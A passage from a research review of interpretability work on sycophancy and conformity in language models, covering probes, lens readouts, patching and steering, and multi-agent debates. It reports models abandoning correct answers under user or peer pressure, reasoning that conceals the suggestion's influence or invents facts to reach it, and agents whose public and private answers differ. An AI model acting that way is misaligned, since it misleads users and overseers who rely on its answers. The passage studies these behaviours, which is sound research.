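| **Agreement with wrong claims** | 39% | 3.5% |
| **Heads common to both top-72 lists** | 57 | 51 |
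| **Rise in agreement when the direction is removed** | 10.5 points | 27 points |

The last row comes from an intervention called projection ablation. Pandey found the direction in the residual stream that separates users' wrong claims from right ones, then deleted the component along it. The deletion had a larger effect on the newer model, which Pandey takes as evidence that post-training left the signal in place and made it easier to reach. But even without this direction, the newer model agreed only about 30% of the time, compared with about 50% for the older one, so its training probably changed something else as well.

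In a controlled experiment that gives clearer evidence, Pandey trained two smaller models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right. Agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

The training hardly affected how well a probe fitted to users' claims sorted plain statements. The probe's AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on randomly shuffled preferences changed the AUC by at most 0.002. The Gemma result is weaker evidence because that probe was already poor before the training.

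The signal also persisted when post-training made a model more sycophantic. Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, agreed with wrong claims 3.6 times as often as the original. Its head scores for the two tasks still correlated at about 0.85, the same as in Mistral-7B.

In the largest models, however, the shared heads were not necessary. Pandey replaced the outputs of all 57 in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, and agreement rose by only 3.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of −10 to +17. Doing the same to random heads had about the same effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other heads can perform the same function.

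Some evidence supports this. Copying states from runs with correct claims into the same heads closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of run, while copying them into random heads closed less than 1%. But redundancy could explain away a null result for almost any set of heads, so it is still unclear how much these 57 contribute.

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for where in the network agreement overrides the error signal, comparing trials in which a model agreed with trials in which it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked about three quarters of the way through the network, at more than twice its final size. Pandey interprets this as later layers overriding a correct judgment. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap kept growing to the last layer, with no sign of an override. The Gemma result is also ambiguous, because a large gap between the groups doesn't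 show that the model ever favored disagreement in the trials where it ended up agreeing.

### Heads that respond to doubt

The users in Pandey's study named a specific wrong answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied vaguer pressure, in which the user doubts the model's answer and asks whether it is sure. When they challenged Gemma-3-4B this way, 21% of its answers went from right to wrong. Another 11% went from wrong to right, so a model that never changed its answers would miss some useful corrections.

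The researchers trained probes to distinguish conversations where the model abandoned a correct answer from those where it kept one. A residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. The labelled conversations include the model's second reply, so the probe may have partly relied on visible phrases such as "My apologies".

Steering gives better evidence of what the internal states do. Steering selected attention heads away from the direction for giving in to the user reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4%. Steering the residual stream had almost no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering the heads reduced the share from 51.7% to 25.0%, but steering attention heads in a random direction also reduced it, to 42.7%.

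Genadi and colleagues compared the direction for giving in with a "truthful" direction from earlier research. The two should be closely related if these heads carry the error signal that Pandey describes. However, they shared only about a third of their top 32 heads, and their average cosine similarity was −0.22 (1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles and −1 means opposite ones). Steering towards truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate, but did little to stop it from abandoning correct ones.

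Pandey attributes the small overlap to differences in prompt formatting, but the difference in labels seems a more basic reason. Pandey labels whether the user is wrong, while Genadi and colleagues label whether the model gives in. A model can represent both facts, and there is no reason for the two directions to coincide.

In *Belief Without Justification* (2026), Noël attributes most sycophancy to a different part of the network, a single weight matrix in one of the small neural networks that follow the attention heads. Weakening the input directions that this matrix amplifies most reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, as Noël had predicted from the structure of its weights. Strengthening those directions raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts.

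Both locations could be right, since attention heads could bring the user's view to the position where the model answers, and a later network could turn it into agreement. But reducing sycophancy by editing weights doesn't show whether the model had registered the error.

### Evidence that the opinion displaces the answer

The evidence for overwriting comes from multiple-choice questions. *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each, placing a user's wrong opinion before each question. On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time.

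The researchers then used the logit lens to track the correct and suggested options through Llama-3.1-8B. In the early layers, the model did not strongly favour either option. When the prompt contained no user opinion, the correct option pulled ahead from around layer 16. When it did contain one, the suggested option was dominant by about layer 19, and the model's full output distribution diverged sharply only after that. The study therefore describes two stages, a late shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the representation.

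The curves show that when the user gave an opinion, the correct option never gained a strong lead at any layer. The opinion seems to have kept the preference for that option from forming, so "overridden" is a poor description, because it suggests that the model first reaches the right answer and then loses it.

Activation patching confirmed that the late layers matter. Replacing Llama's state with one from a run without the user's opinion cut agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But the researchers made these swaps at the last of Llama's 32 layers, where the model has almost finished computing its answer, so the result doesn't show where the opinion began to affect the answer.

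Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, go further and argue that authority erases the correct answer. They gave three models questions from US medical licensing exams and added a hint after the options that a certain person favored one of them. That person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and all four backed the same wrong option.

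The physician had by far the largest effect. Accuracy was roughly 60% without a hint and fell to 34% in Gemma-2-9B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The logit lens showed the hinted letter overtaking the correct one at layers 28, 29 and 17, respectively.

To check whether Gemma's activations still encoded the correct answer, the researchers trained probes to read the correct letter from activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with one. The probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% on questions where Gemma followed the physician, far below the 25% expected from guessing, but the probes still worked on questions where it resisted. Hints from lower-ranking speakers reduced the probes' accuracy less.

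Joswin and colleagues conclude that the model has erased the correct answer, not just moved it elsewhere, because a more flexible, non-linear probe also failed to find it. This doesn't follow, because both probes had learned only where the correct letter sits when there is no hint, so neither could find it if it had moved. Ruling out a move would require a probe trained on the hinted prompts.

The 5% also has a simpler explanation. Without a hint, the correct letter is usually the one the model is about to output, so a probe may learn to predict the output instead of the correct answer. When the model switches to B, such a probe will predict B and be scored as wrong, even if the model still represents the correct answer.

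One of the study's examples suggests that some of the knowledge survives. Gemma had to choose the expected urine values for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. With the physician's hint, it still reasoned that bicarbonate would be low, but chose option C, which lists it as high. Other examples fit the erasure account better. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B correctly linked a caramel-like odour to maple syrup urine disease. When the physician backed an answer that fits phenylketonuria, the model attributed the odour to that disease instead.

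### Whether the speaker's expertise matters

*When Truth Is Overridden* reached the opposite conclusion about authority. Its users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in a field, but the level they claimed changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. The internal states for the three levels also largely overlapped, so the researchers concluded that the models don't represent expertise.

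Joswin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the prompts. Their speakers held recognised positions in the question's field, whereas many of the earlier study's descriptions of speakers were vague, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. The earlier study also matched speakers with questions at random, so someone junior in machine learning might give an opinion on school biology. Users in that study stated their own expertise, which a model could reasonably discount, and the hints came after the question instead of before it.

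The point about self-description is the weakest. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, models agreed with "I believe" statements an average of 13.6 percentage points more than with "they believe" statements. On that evidence, describing the physician in the third person should have made the hint less persuasive.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a user's tentative suggestion with that of a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often three models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one.

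| Model | User, answer only | Professor, answer only | User, with reasoning | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 84% | 8% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 50% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 51% | 25% | 18% |

The professor was much more persuasive for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Llama. Llama did respond to some claims of authority, since the physician's hint affected it most. A specific credential in the right field probably matters more than a general claim of skill, but this is a guess because none of the three studies varied these features one at a time.

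### How an opinion redirects the search for an answer

A later experiment helps reconcile the evidence for an error signal with the evidence for erasure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the components that carry the user's opinion from those that produce an answer. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option.

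Their control prompt omits the user's opinion and instead swaps the letters of two answers. Suppose the correct answer is helium, option D, and the user suggests B. In the control, helium becomes option B, so the model should answer B. A model that defers to the user also changes its answer from D to B, but that change is a mistake. A component that affects the answer after an opinion but not after a swap is probably handling the opinion.

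The researchers patched the state at the final position from the plain prompt into each of the altered prompts, one layer at a time. They measured the effect as

$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. A value of 0 means that the patch at layer $\ell$ did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

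Patches for the swapped letters had almost no effect until layer 17, while patches for the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12. The user's view therefore reaches the final position before the logit lens shows it, and several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Two groups of attention heads account for much of this behavior. Early "opinion heads" carry the user's suggested option but little information about the correct one. Later "answer retrieval heads" normally carry the correct option, but when the user suggests an option, they carry that one instead. Switching off a small set of opinion heads removed most of Llama's sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the opinion.

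These results explain that a probe at the final position loses the correct letter because the retrieval heads fetch a different one. The model can still work out the correct answer from the same prompt, and usually does when the opinion heads are turned off. "Erasure" is too strong a word for this, since the opinion redirects the model's search without destroying the answer it would have found.

The results don't confirm Pandey's account either. The studies mostly measured different things, and a model could answer correctly when the user's opinion is blocked without judging the user wrong while agreeing. Chen and colleagues also suspect that Pandey's heads track truthfulness rather than the opinion itself, since Pandey found them by comparing users' right and wrong claims.

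| Study | What it measured | What happened when the model gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Whether the user's claim is wrong | The signal persisted, most clearly in Qwen3-8B |
| Genadi and colleagues | Whether the model gives in to doubt | Some attention heads carried a readable signal |
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | The score of each answer letter | The correct letter never took a strong lead |
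| Joswin and colleagues | The correct letter, as encoded without a hint | The hinted letter took its place |
| Chen and colleagues | The answer that each head carries | Retrieval heads carried the suggested letter |

A model's activations could therefore contain both a signal that the user is wrong and the letter B as the upcoming answer. The tasks also differ, because Pandey's users ask whether they are correct, so the model has to judge the claim to reply, whereas it can answer a multiple-choice question without checking the hint. Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt suggestions in one setting that they reject in the other, so an error signal found with Pandey's prompts may be missing with multiple-choice ones.

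Researchers could settle much of the dispute by training a probe to detect whether a hint is wrong, then applying it to multiple-choice trials in which the model followed the hint, at layers beyond the one where the correct letter disappears. If the probe still worked there, the model would have kept an error signal while agreeing. Researchers would then have to intervene on that signal to find out whether it affects anything.

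### Different kinds of agreement

The answer may also depend on the kind of pressure, though Chen and colleagues found that the opinion heads work in much the same way across several formats. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the model answered in its own words, when the user gave an opinion only after the model's first answer, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it (for example, describing hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars"). The heads are therefore unlikely to just copy a word or letter.

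The overlap fell to four of ten when the user only asked whether the model was sure. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback strongly encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. If so, the model represents the right answer while abandoning it. But the model's first reply already contains that answer, so the heads may encode what the model said earlier without marking it as true.

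Agreement on matters of taste seems to involve a different signal from agreement on facts. Pandey tested contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" and found that many of the same heads responded to them, but the heads' outputs pointed almost at right angles to the direction for factual errors. Silencing the heads changed agreement with these claims only slightly, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

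Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and excessive praise. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could reliably answer on its own. They defined a direction for each behaviour as the average difference between activations with and without it.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false claims were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering along any one of the three directions changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two. A model could therefore agree with false claims less often without also agreeing less with true ones.

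Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, after a sentence such as "18 − 12 = 5" had already appeared. The unsteered model also agreed with almost none of the false claims, so most of the false replies must have come from the dataset. The results show that the model can tell a false reply from a true one when it processes the text, but they aren't direct proof that a model registers an error when it gives in on its own.

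Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive into agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They tested a Gemma-2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure, using system prompts to give it a matching personality. A classifier given only the replies identified the type with 57.8% accuracy, while probes on the activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

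The probes could have reached perfect accuracy by learning to recognise the system prompts, since each type had its own. Without the personalities, probes still separated the types with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But in that test each type had its own kind of situation, so the probes may have detected the situation rather than a way of agreeing.

The interventions suggest that the three types have a common core, since they shared a main direction and differed only in smaller components. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour, while the conflict-avoidance directions reproduced only 40%. Removing a type's directions from a run that already showed that behaviour changed the output by less than 7%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these behaviours redundantly. Pandey draws a similar conclusion about the heads in the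 70B models.

### Agreement that develops during reasoning

Most of these experiments read the model's internal state just before a short answer. Feng and colleagues instead followed three models through a written chain of thought. They used the Tuned Lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a separate correction for each layer so that middle layers decode more accurately. At ten points in the reasoning, they subtracted the logit of the suggested answer from the logit of the answer the model had given without a suggestion.

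The final layer already leaned towards the suggestion before the model had written anything. Telling the model to reason step by step weakened this lean even before it began reasoning. During the reasoning, some runs that had first favoured the suggestion moved away from it, while others that had first favoured the model's own answer moved towards the suggestion. When the model agreed with the suggestion both with and without reasoning, the lean grew stronger as it reasoned.

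Feng and colleagues conclude that reading the prompt doesn't determine whether a model will give in. The direction of these trends partly reflects their choice to group runs by the answers the model gave with and without reasoning, so a group of runs that end in agreement has to finish on the side of the suggestion. The gradual change along the way is more informative because it suggests that the text the model writes affects the outcome.

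The text often didn't reveal this change. When reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, the model usually didn't mention the suggestion or give extra attention to the suggested option. The models were more likely to openly reject a suggestion from a professor than one from a user.

When the model gave in on a question with a correct answer, the most common pattern was for its reasoning to support a different answer, or none, and for its conclusion to switch to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. In those runs the written reasoning supported the wrong answer too, so a reader who saw only the text might take it for an honest mistake.

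## Agents that give in to a majority and still represent their own premise

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. The participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, which *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as a reference point for language models. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models abandoned an average of 22.8% of their correct multiple-choice answers when their peers all gave the same wrong answer. The figure rose to 71.0% when the models had to recall a fact without answer options.

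Developers sometimes let several agents debate a question until they agree. If some agents only repeat the majority's answer, the agreement looks stronger than it is. Ni and Zou examined whether the activations of agents that had given in still encoded the reasoning behind the answer they had abandoned.

### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou use questions that take two steps to answer. One asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is. To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the basilica is in Spain and then recall Spain's capital. They call Spain the bridge. Nobody mentions Spain in the conversation, so if it shows up in the activations, the model must have supplied it.

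The agent first answers alone. Scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the agent to answer again. Rome is the correct answer to a different question, whose bridge is Italy. Ni and Zou apply the J-lens at the start of the second answer, before the agent has written any of it.

They measure how often the bridge is among the lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtract the rate for an unrelated bridge of the same kind, such as another country. A score of 0.85 means that the bridge's rate was 85 percentage points higher than the unrelated bridge's, averaged over a set of layers.

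Ni and Zou first tried to read out the agent's answer itself, as a multiple-choice letter, but the method failed a basic check. In the check, a coordinator told the agent to report a particular letter whatever its own answer was, so the researchers knew that its preferred and stated answers differed. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. It also ranked the original letter first in only about 6% of agents that had given in to peers. Without the failed check, that low rate would have looked like evidence that the peers had sincerely persuaded them. The same flaw could affect the single-user studies in which the correct letter seemed to be erased.

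For each of four models, Ni and Zou fixed the layers, question categories and hypotheses before collecting any test data. They used only facts for which the model could complete both the whole statement and each step separately, which left 3% to 9% of a large dataset, depending on the model.

### The bridge in agents that gave in

The table shows the results with three peers, first with the agent's earlier answer visible and then with it hidden.

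| Model | Gave in (visible) | Bridge score (visible) | Gave in (hidden) | Bridge score (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The bridge scores cover only agents that gave the peers' answer. When the earlier answer was visible, these agents still represented their own bridge in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama, the score was close to zero.

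The logit lens scored much lower for the same agents, at 0.06 or less. The comparison is fairest for Gemma, because Ni and Zou chose its layers without looking at the logit lens. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, they chose layers where the J-lens had done better on development data. In Gemma agents that kept their answer, the two lenses scored about the same (0.61 and 0.54), but in agents that gave in, the J-lens scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05.

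These signals are fairly faint. If the bridge has to be among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other models. Without a cutoff, the J-lens still ranks the bridge well above the control in every model, including Llama.

The 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B comes from only 54 agents, and the questions they gave in on had an unusually readable bridge from the start. A more informative comparison uses the same questions and measures the bridge score against conversations in which the peers agreed with the agent. The bridge was weaker in every model when agents gave in, with the score falling to 89% of its level in those conversations for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama.

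The Sagrada Família example is also atypical of the results. On questions about capitals, no agents gave in with three of the models, and only 14 did with Qwen3.6-27B. The evidence comes mostly from questions about where people were born or went to university.

How often agents gave in also depended on what the peers said. When the peers also stated a false bridge, for instance that the Sagrada Família is in Italy, agents gave in about as often as without it, or more often. When the peers named the right country but the wrong capital, agents gave in 0% to 24% of the time.

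### With the earlier answer hidden

If the agent's own answer, Madrid, is still in the conversation, the model could get the bridge, Spain, from that answer instead of from the question. Ni and Zou therefore replaced the answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. Agents that gave in still represented the bridge in all four models. They also represented it when they had not answered before the peers spoke, with scores from 0.21 to 0.50. A model can therefore work out the bridge from the question while giving the majority's answer.

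Hiding the answer also made agents give in more often in every model except Llama, with the largest increase in Qwen3.5-4B. On questions where Qwen3.5-4B gave in under both conditions, hiding the answer lowered the bridge score by 0.44, so a good part of its original score depended on seeing that answer. In the same comparison for Llama, hiding the answer raised the score by 0.23.

A further control partly addresses whether a model represents Spain whenever it reads about the Sagrada Família, regardless of whether it disagrees with anyone. A coordinator required every agent to state a given answer whatever it believed, and nearly all complied. The question was the same, but the bridge score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. So the question alone doesn't automatically produce the bridge. Agents that gave in to peers did represent the bridge, which suggests that they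 had worked on the problem and hadn't only copied an answer. The control used development data, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the main results.

### Why a low score doesn't prove a changed mind

The same control limits what we can infer from a low score. An agent that has been given its answer doesn't need to solve the problem, so the bridge can be missing even when nothing has persuaded the agent.

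Llama's score of 0.03 is weak evidence that the peers had convinced it, because it scored 0.25 with its earlier answer hidden. It also scored 0.20 in an unscripted debate among three copies of the model, with the earlier answer visible, though that figure comes from only 29 agents. A low score can also occur when an agent keeps its answer. In Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the score fell about as far when peers agreed with the agent but one of them mentioned a different bridge.

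Even a high score doesn't show that an agent is still as confident in its answer. Ni and Zou describe the bridge as a represented premise and avoid calling it a belief. An agent could represent Spain and still have become less sure that the answer is Madrid.

### Traces of the peers' premise

Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, although nobody had stated that bridge either. The scores were 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. On average, these agents represented both premises, but Ni and Zou didn't test whether any single agent represented both at once.

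Agents that resisted the same pressure had smaller traces of the peers' bridge, at 0.16 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.03 and 0.02 for the other two models. These traces may be unexpressed updates, but only the 0.16 is clearly above the 0.00 to 0.03 that Ni and Zou measured when one peer briefly mentioned the wrong answer and then rejected it.

The traces may also reflect association. The answer Rome points to one bridge, Italy, but in most of the other categories the peers' answer fits many. For instance, if the peers name a country as someone's birthplace, the bridge could be any city in that country. The results therefore don't show that agents reconstructed the reasoning behind the peers' answer.

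### Bringing the original answer back

Ni and Zou tested whether agents that had given in could still use their own bridge. They added the bridge's J-lens direction to the agents' residual stream and checked whether the original answer became the most likely next token. At the most effective strength, it did in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. The share was at most 4% in Gemma, no higher than with an unrelated bridge, and zero in Llama.

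The method itself worked in all four models, since adding the direction of the original answer restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases. The Qwen results are tentative, because Ni and Zou picked the best injection strength after seeing the outcomes and the 27B model's advantage over the control is small. The failures in the other two models don't prove that those models didn't use the bridge, because an injection at one position may miss how a model uses it. Ni and Zou also didn't test the injection in Llama with the earlier answer hidden, the setting in which its bridge was readable.

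The Qwen agents come closest to what Kelman called compliance, because they still represented the premise of their own answer and could act on it.

If agents keep their original premise, a group might answer more accurately by counting the answers its members represent internally instead of the ones they state. Ni and Zou tested this in the unscripted debates by taking the candidate answer that the J-lens ranked highest as each agent's vote. After the first round of discussion, the most common stated answer was correct for 71% to 81% of facts, depending on the model, and the most common answer read from activations was correct for 69% to 79%. Stated votes were at least as accurate in every model.

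Only Qwen3.6-27B broke this pattern, and only in later rounds. The accuracy of its stated answers fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the votes read from its activations stayed 66% to 69% accurate. The cause of the fall is still unknown, but conformity doesn't explain it. Of the 648 agents that had been right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and 2 adopted a peer's answer.

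### Suppressed features in the middle layers

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found that less of the original answer remained in a model's activations under group pressure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with high confidence, each accompanied by arguments from three other models for the same wrong option. On 76% of the questions, the model's activations at layer 25 were closer to those typical of the wrong letter than to those typical of the right one, which they counted as yielding.

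They then patched states from runs without the peers into runs with them. Patches up to layer 12 had no effect, because later layers could still attend to the peers' arguments. Patches began to work at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards they restored 96.8% of the probability that the correct answer had lost. The peers' influence therefore reaches the answer position through attention, mainly between layers 14 and 18. These layers are close to where Chen and colleagues found a single user's opinion entering the same model.

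Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 to find out what changes under pressure. Resetting the 100 features that the pressure had altered most to their normal values lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, while resetting only those that had strengthened did almost nothing. They conclude that pressure mostly suppresses features of ordinary reasoning and doesn't switch on a special circuit for agreeing.

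However, this reset raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points, and most of the probability that the suggested answer lost went to the other two wrong options. Restoring the suppressed features evidently made the suggested answer less likely, but it was not enough to recover the correct one.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding is compatible with Ni and Zou's because the two studies looked for different things. Kumarappan and Mujoo tracked answer letters, and Ni and Zou's own readout had failed on those. A model could lose its preference for the correct letter and still represent a premise that supports it.

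The second main finding is that models already tend to yield to pressure before post-training. The tendency therefore can't originate in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a part of post-training that rewards replies people like, though researchers often blame RLHF for sycophancy. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have had no post-training, with their finished versions in four model families under three kinds of pressure. The base models yielded at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In Qwen, when the peers' arguments appeared as if the model had written them itself, yielding fell from 92.0% in the base model to 37.9% after post-training. Post-training as a whole seems to have reduced the tendency.

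The model yielded far less often when one of its three peers dissented. Yielding fell from 76% to 5% when the dissenter argued for the correct answer, and to 13% when the dissenter named it without giving reasons.

### Conformity without a speaker

Kumarappan and Mujoo also removed the peers and left a single unattributed sentence giving the wrong answer. Llama still gave in on 64% of questions. This suggests a rival explanation, that the model responds mainly to the asserted answer itself and much less to the group.

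*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* tested this with six open-weight models. Each model answered a question, received six lines asserting the same wrong option, and answered again. The conditions differed only in how the lines were attributed.

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
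| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from named peers | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Naming ordinary speakers added nothing to the effect, but an expert panel added about 13 points. Asserting an option that didn't exist flipped only 15.2% of answers, so the models weren't just copying a letter. In a separate test on two of the models, a retrieved reference was as persuasive as an expert, while labelling the same lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%. The study's interpretation is that models treat a repeated answer as evidence and weigh it by how credible the context seems.

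In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on sentences with a missing word. They asked each question 100 times with and without ten fictitious participants who all chose the same word. Models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes produced it on their own, and 30 points more often if they had never produced it but its meaning was close to their preferred answer. Words with a very different meaning showed no increase, so the group mostly moved models between answers that were already plausible to them.

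This explanation could apply to Ni and Zou's experiment, since their peers repeat one sentence word for word. Their measurement holds whatever caused the agent to switch, because the bridge was in the activations. But "dissent" may be the wrong word for it, since an agent that took three repetitions of Rome as evidence could be partly convinced and still represent Spain. Repeating the experiment with unattributed lines would show whether the bridge persists to the same degree when there are no peers to comply with.

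Agents sometimes change their answers even without seeing a peer's answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer exam questions and kept the questions on which the agents disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without any information about the others. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the others' choices. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. A count of changed answers therefore combines instability, useful correction and harmful conformity.

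### Conforming to be accepted

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people follow a group. Informational influence means treating other people's answers as evidence about what is true, while normative influence means going along to gain approval or avoid conflict. The speaker-free results fit informational influence.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests for normative conformity using a vote with no right answer. A model had to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave it a private preference and told it that other members of the group preferred the other fruit. Four of six models followed the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when the prompt added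 that the vote would count in its performance review.

Whether others could see the vote carries no information about fruit, so repeated evidence can't explain these differences. They resemble Kelman's finding that compliance depends on being watched. The motive is less certain, because a model may have learned from human text how people vote in these situations. The effect also depends heavily on the setting, since Llama-3.1-8B didn't conform in any of these conditions but gave in on 90% of Ni and Zou's questions.

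Bito and colleagues also compared the two kinds of influence inside Llama-3.1-70B. They measured how its activations shifted when the ballot became named and when the prompt said that the peers had seen the room. Up to about layer 25, the two shifts pointed in roughly opposite directions, which the researchers take as a sign of separate mechanisms. But each comparison also changed a sentence in the prompt, and sentences about different things will shift the activations differently whether or not the model conforms. A better test would compare votes that changed with votes that didn't, under identical wording.

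### Private opinions in agent groups

Other researchers compare what agents say in a group with what they say in private. This method doesn't require access to activations, but it still measures outputs rather than internal representations.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group reject a norm but go along with it because each believes the others accept it. Groups of 20 agents discussed policies such as a return to the office. The prompts assigned 16 of them a private opinion against the policy. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents failed to oppose it in public. Their prompts also told them to fit in and described apparent group support. When both were removed, the rate was still 52% to 92%.

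These figures count neutral statements as conformity, so they include agents that kept quiet about their objections as well as agents that praised the policy. YS also asked for the agents' private opinions only before the discussion. The experiment therefore shows that agents often don't voice an opinion they were assigned, but not that they still held it afterwards.

In *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), four agents running on the same model each decided privately and for itself whether to approve, block or review a case, then decided again after reading scripted comments that hinted at a wrong decision. Accuracy fell in all nine models, most sharply in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 77.0% to 29.2%. When the researchers showed each agent what the others had decided in private, between 62% and 100% of the agents that had abandoned a correct decision returned to it.

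Sheshanarayana and colleagues interpret this as the repair of a false belief about the group. But the other agents' private decisions were mostly correct, so an agent that just followed the visible majority would have recovered too. Showing agents private decisions that were mostly wrong could separate the two explanations.

Agents can also do the reverse, accepting a false answer in private without endorsing it in public. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, placed one or three agents that kept asserting a false answer among ten agents discussing a factual question. After each of 16 rounds, they asked the ordinary agents for their answer in a separate call that the others couldn't see. With three agents asserting the false answer, the ordinary agents gave it in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. Ordinary agents whose private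 answer was still correct endorsed the false one in 2.3% of turns.

The agents here mostly did not voice the group's influence in discussion, whereas Ni and Zou's agents mostly did not voice their original premise. It may matter that the attackers were a minority, since minorities tend to change people's private judgments more than their public behaviour. The format may matter too, because an agent could hedge, ask a question or change the subject in the discussion, but was asked directly for an answer in the private call. That call also included the last five rounds of discussion, so the agent could still see the attackers' claims. The private answers show that the agents would repeat the false claim when asked, but not whether their activations still represented the true one.

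## When the internal representation changes as well

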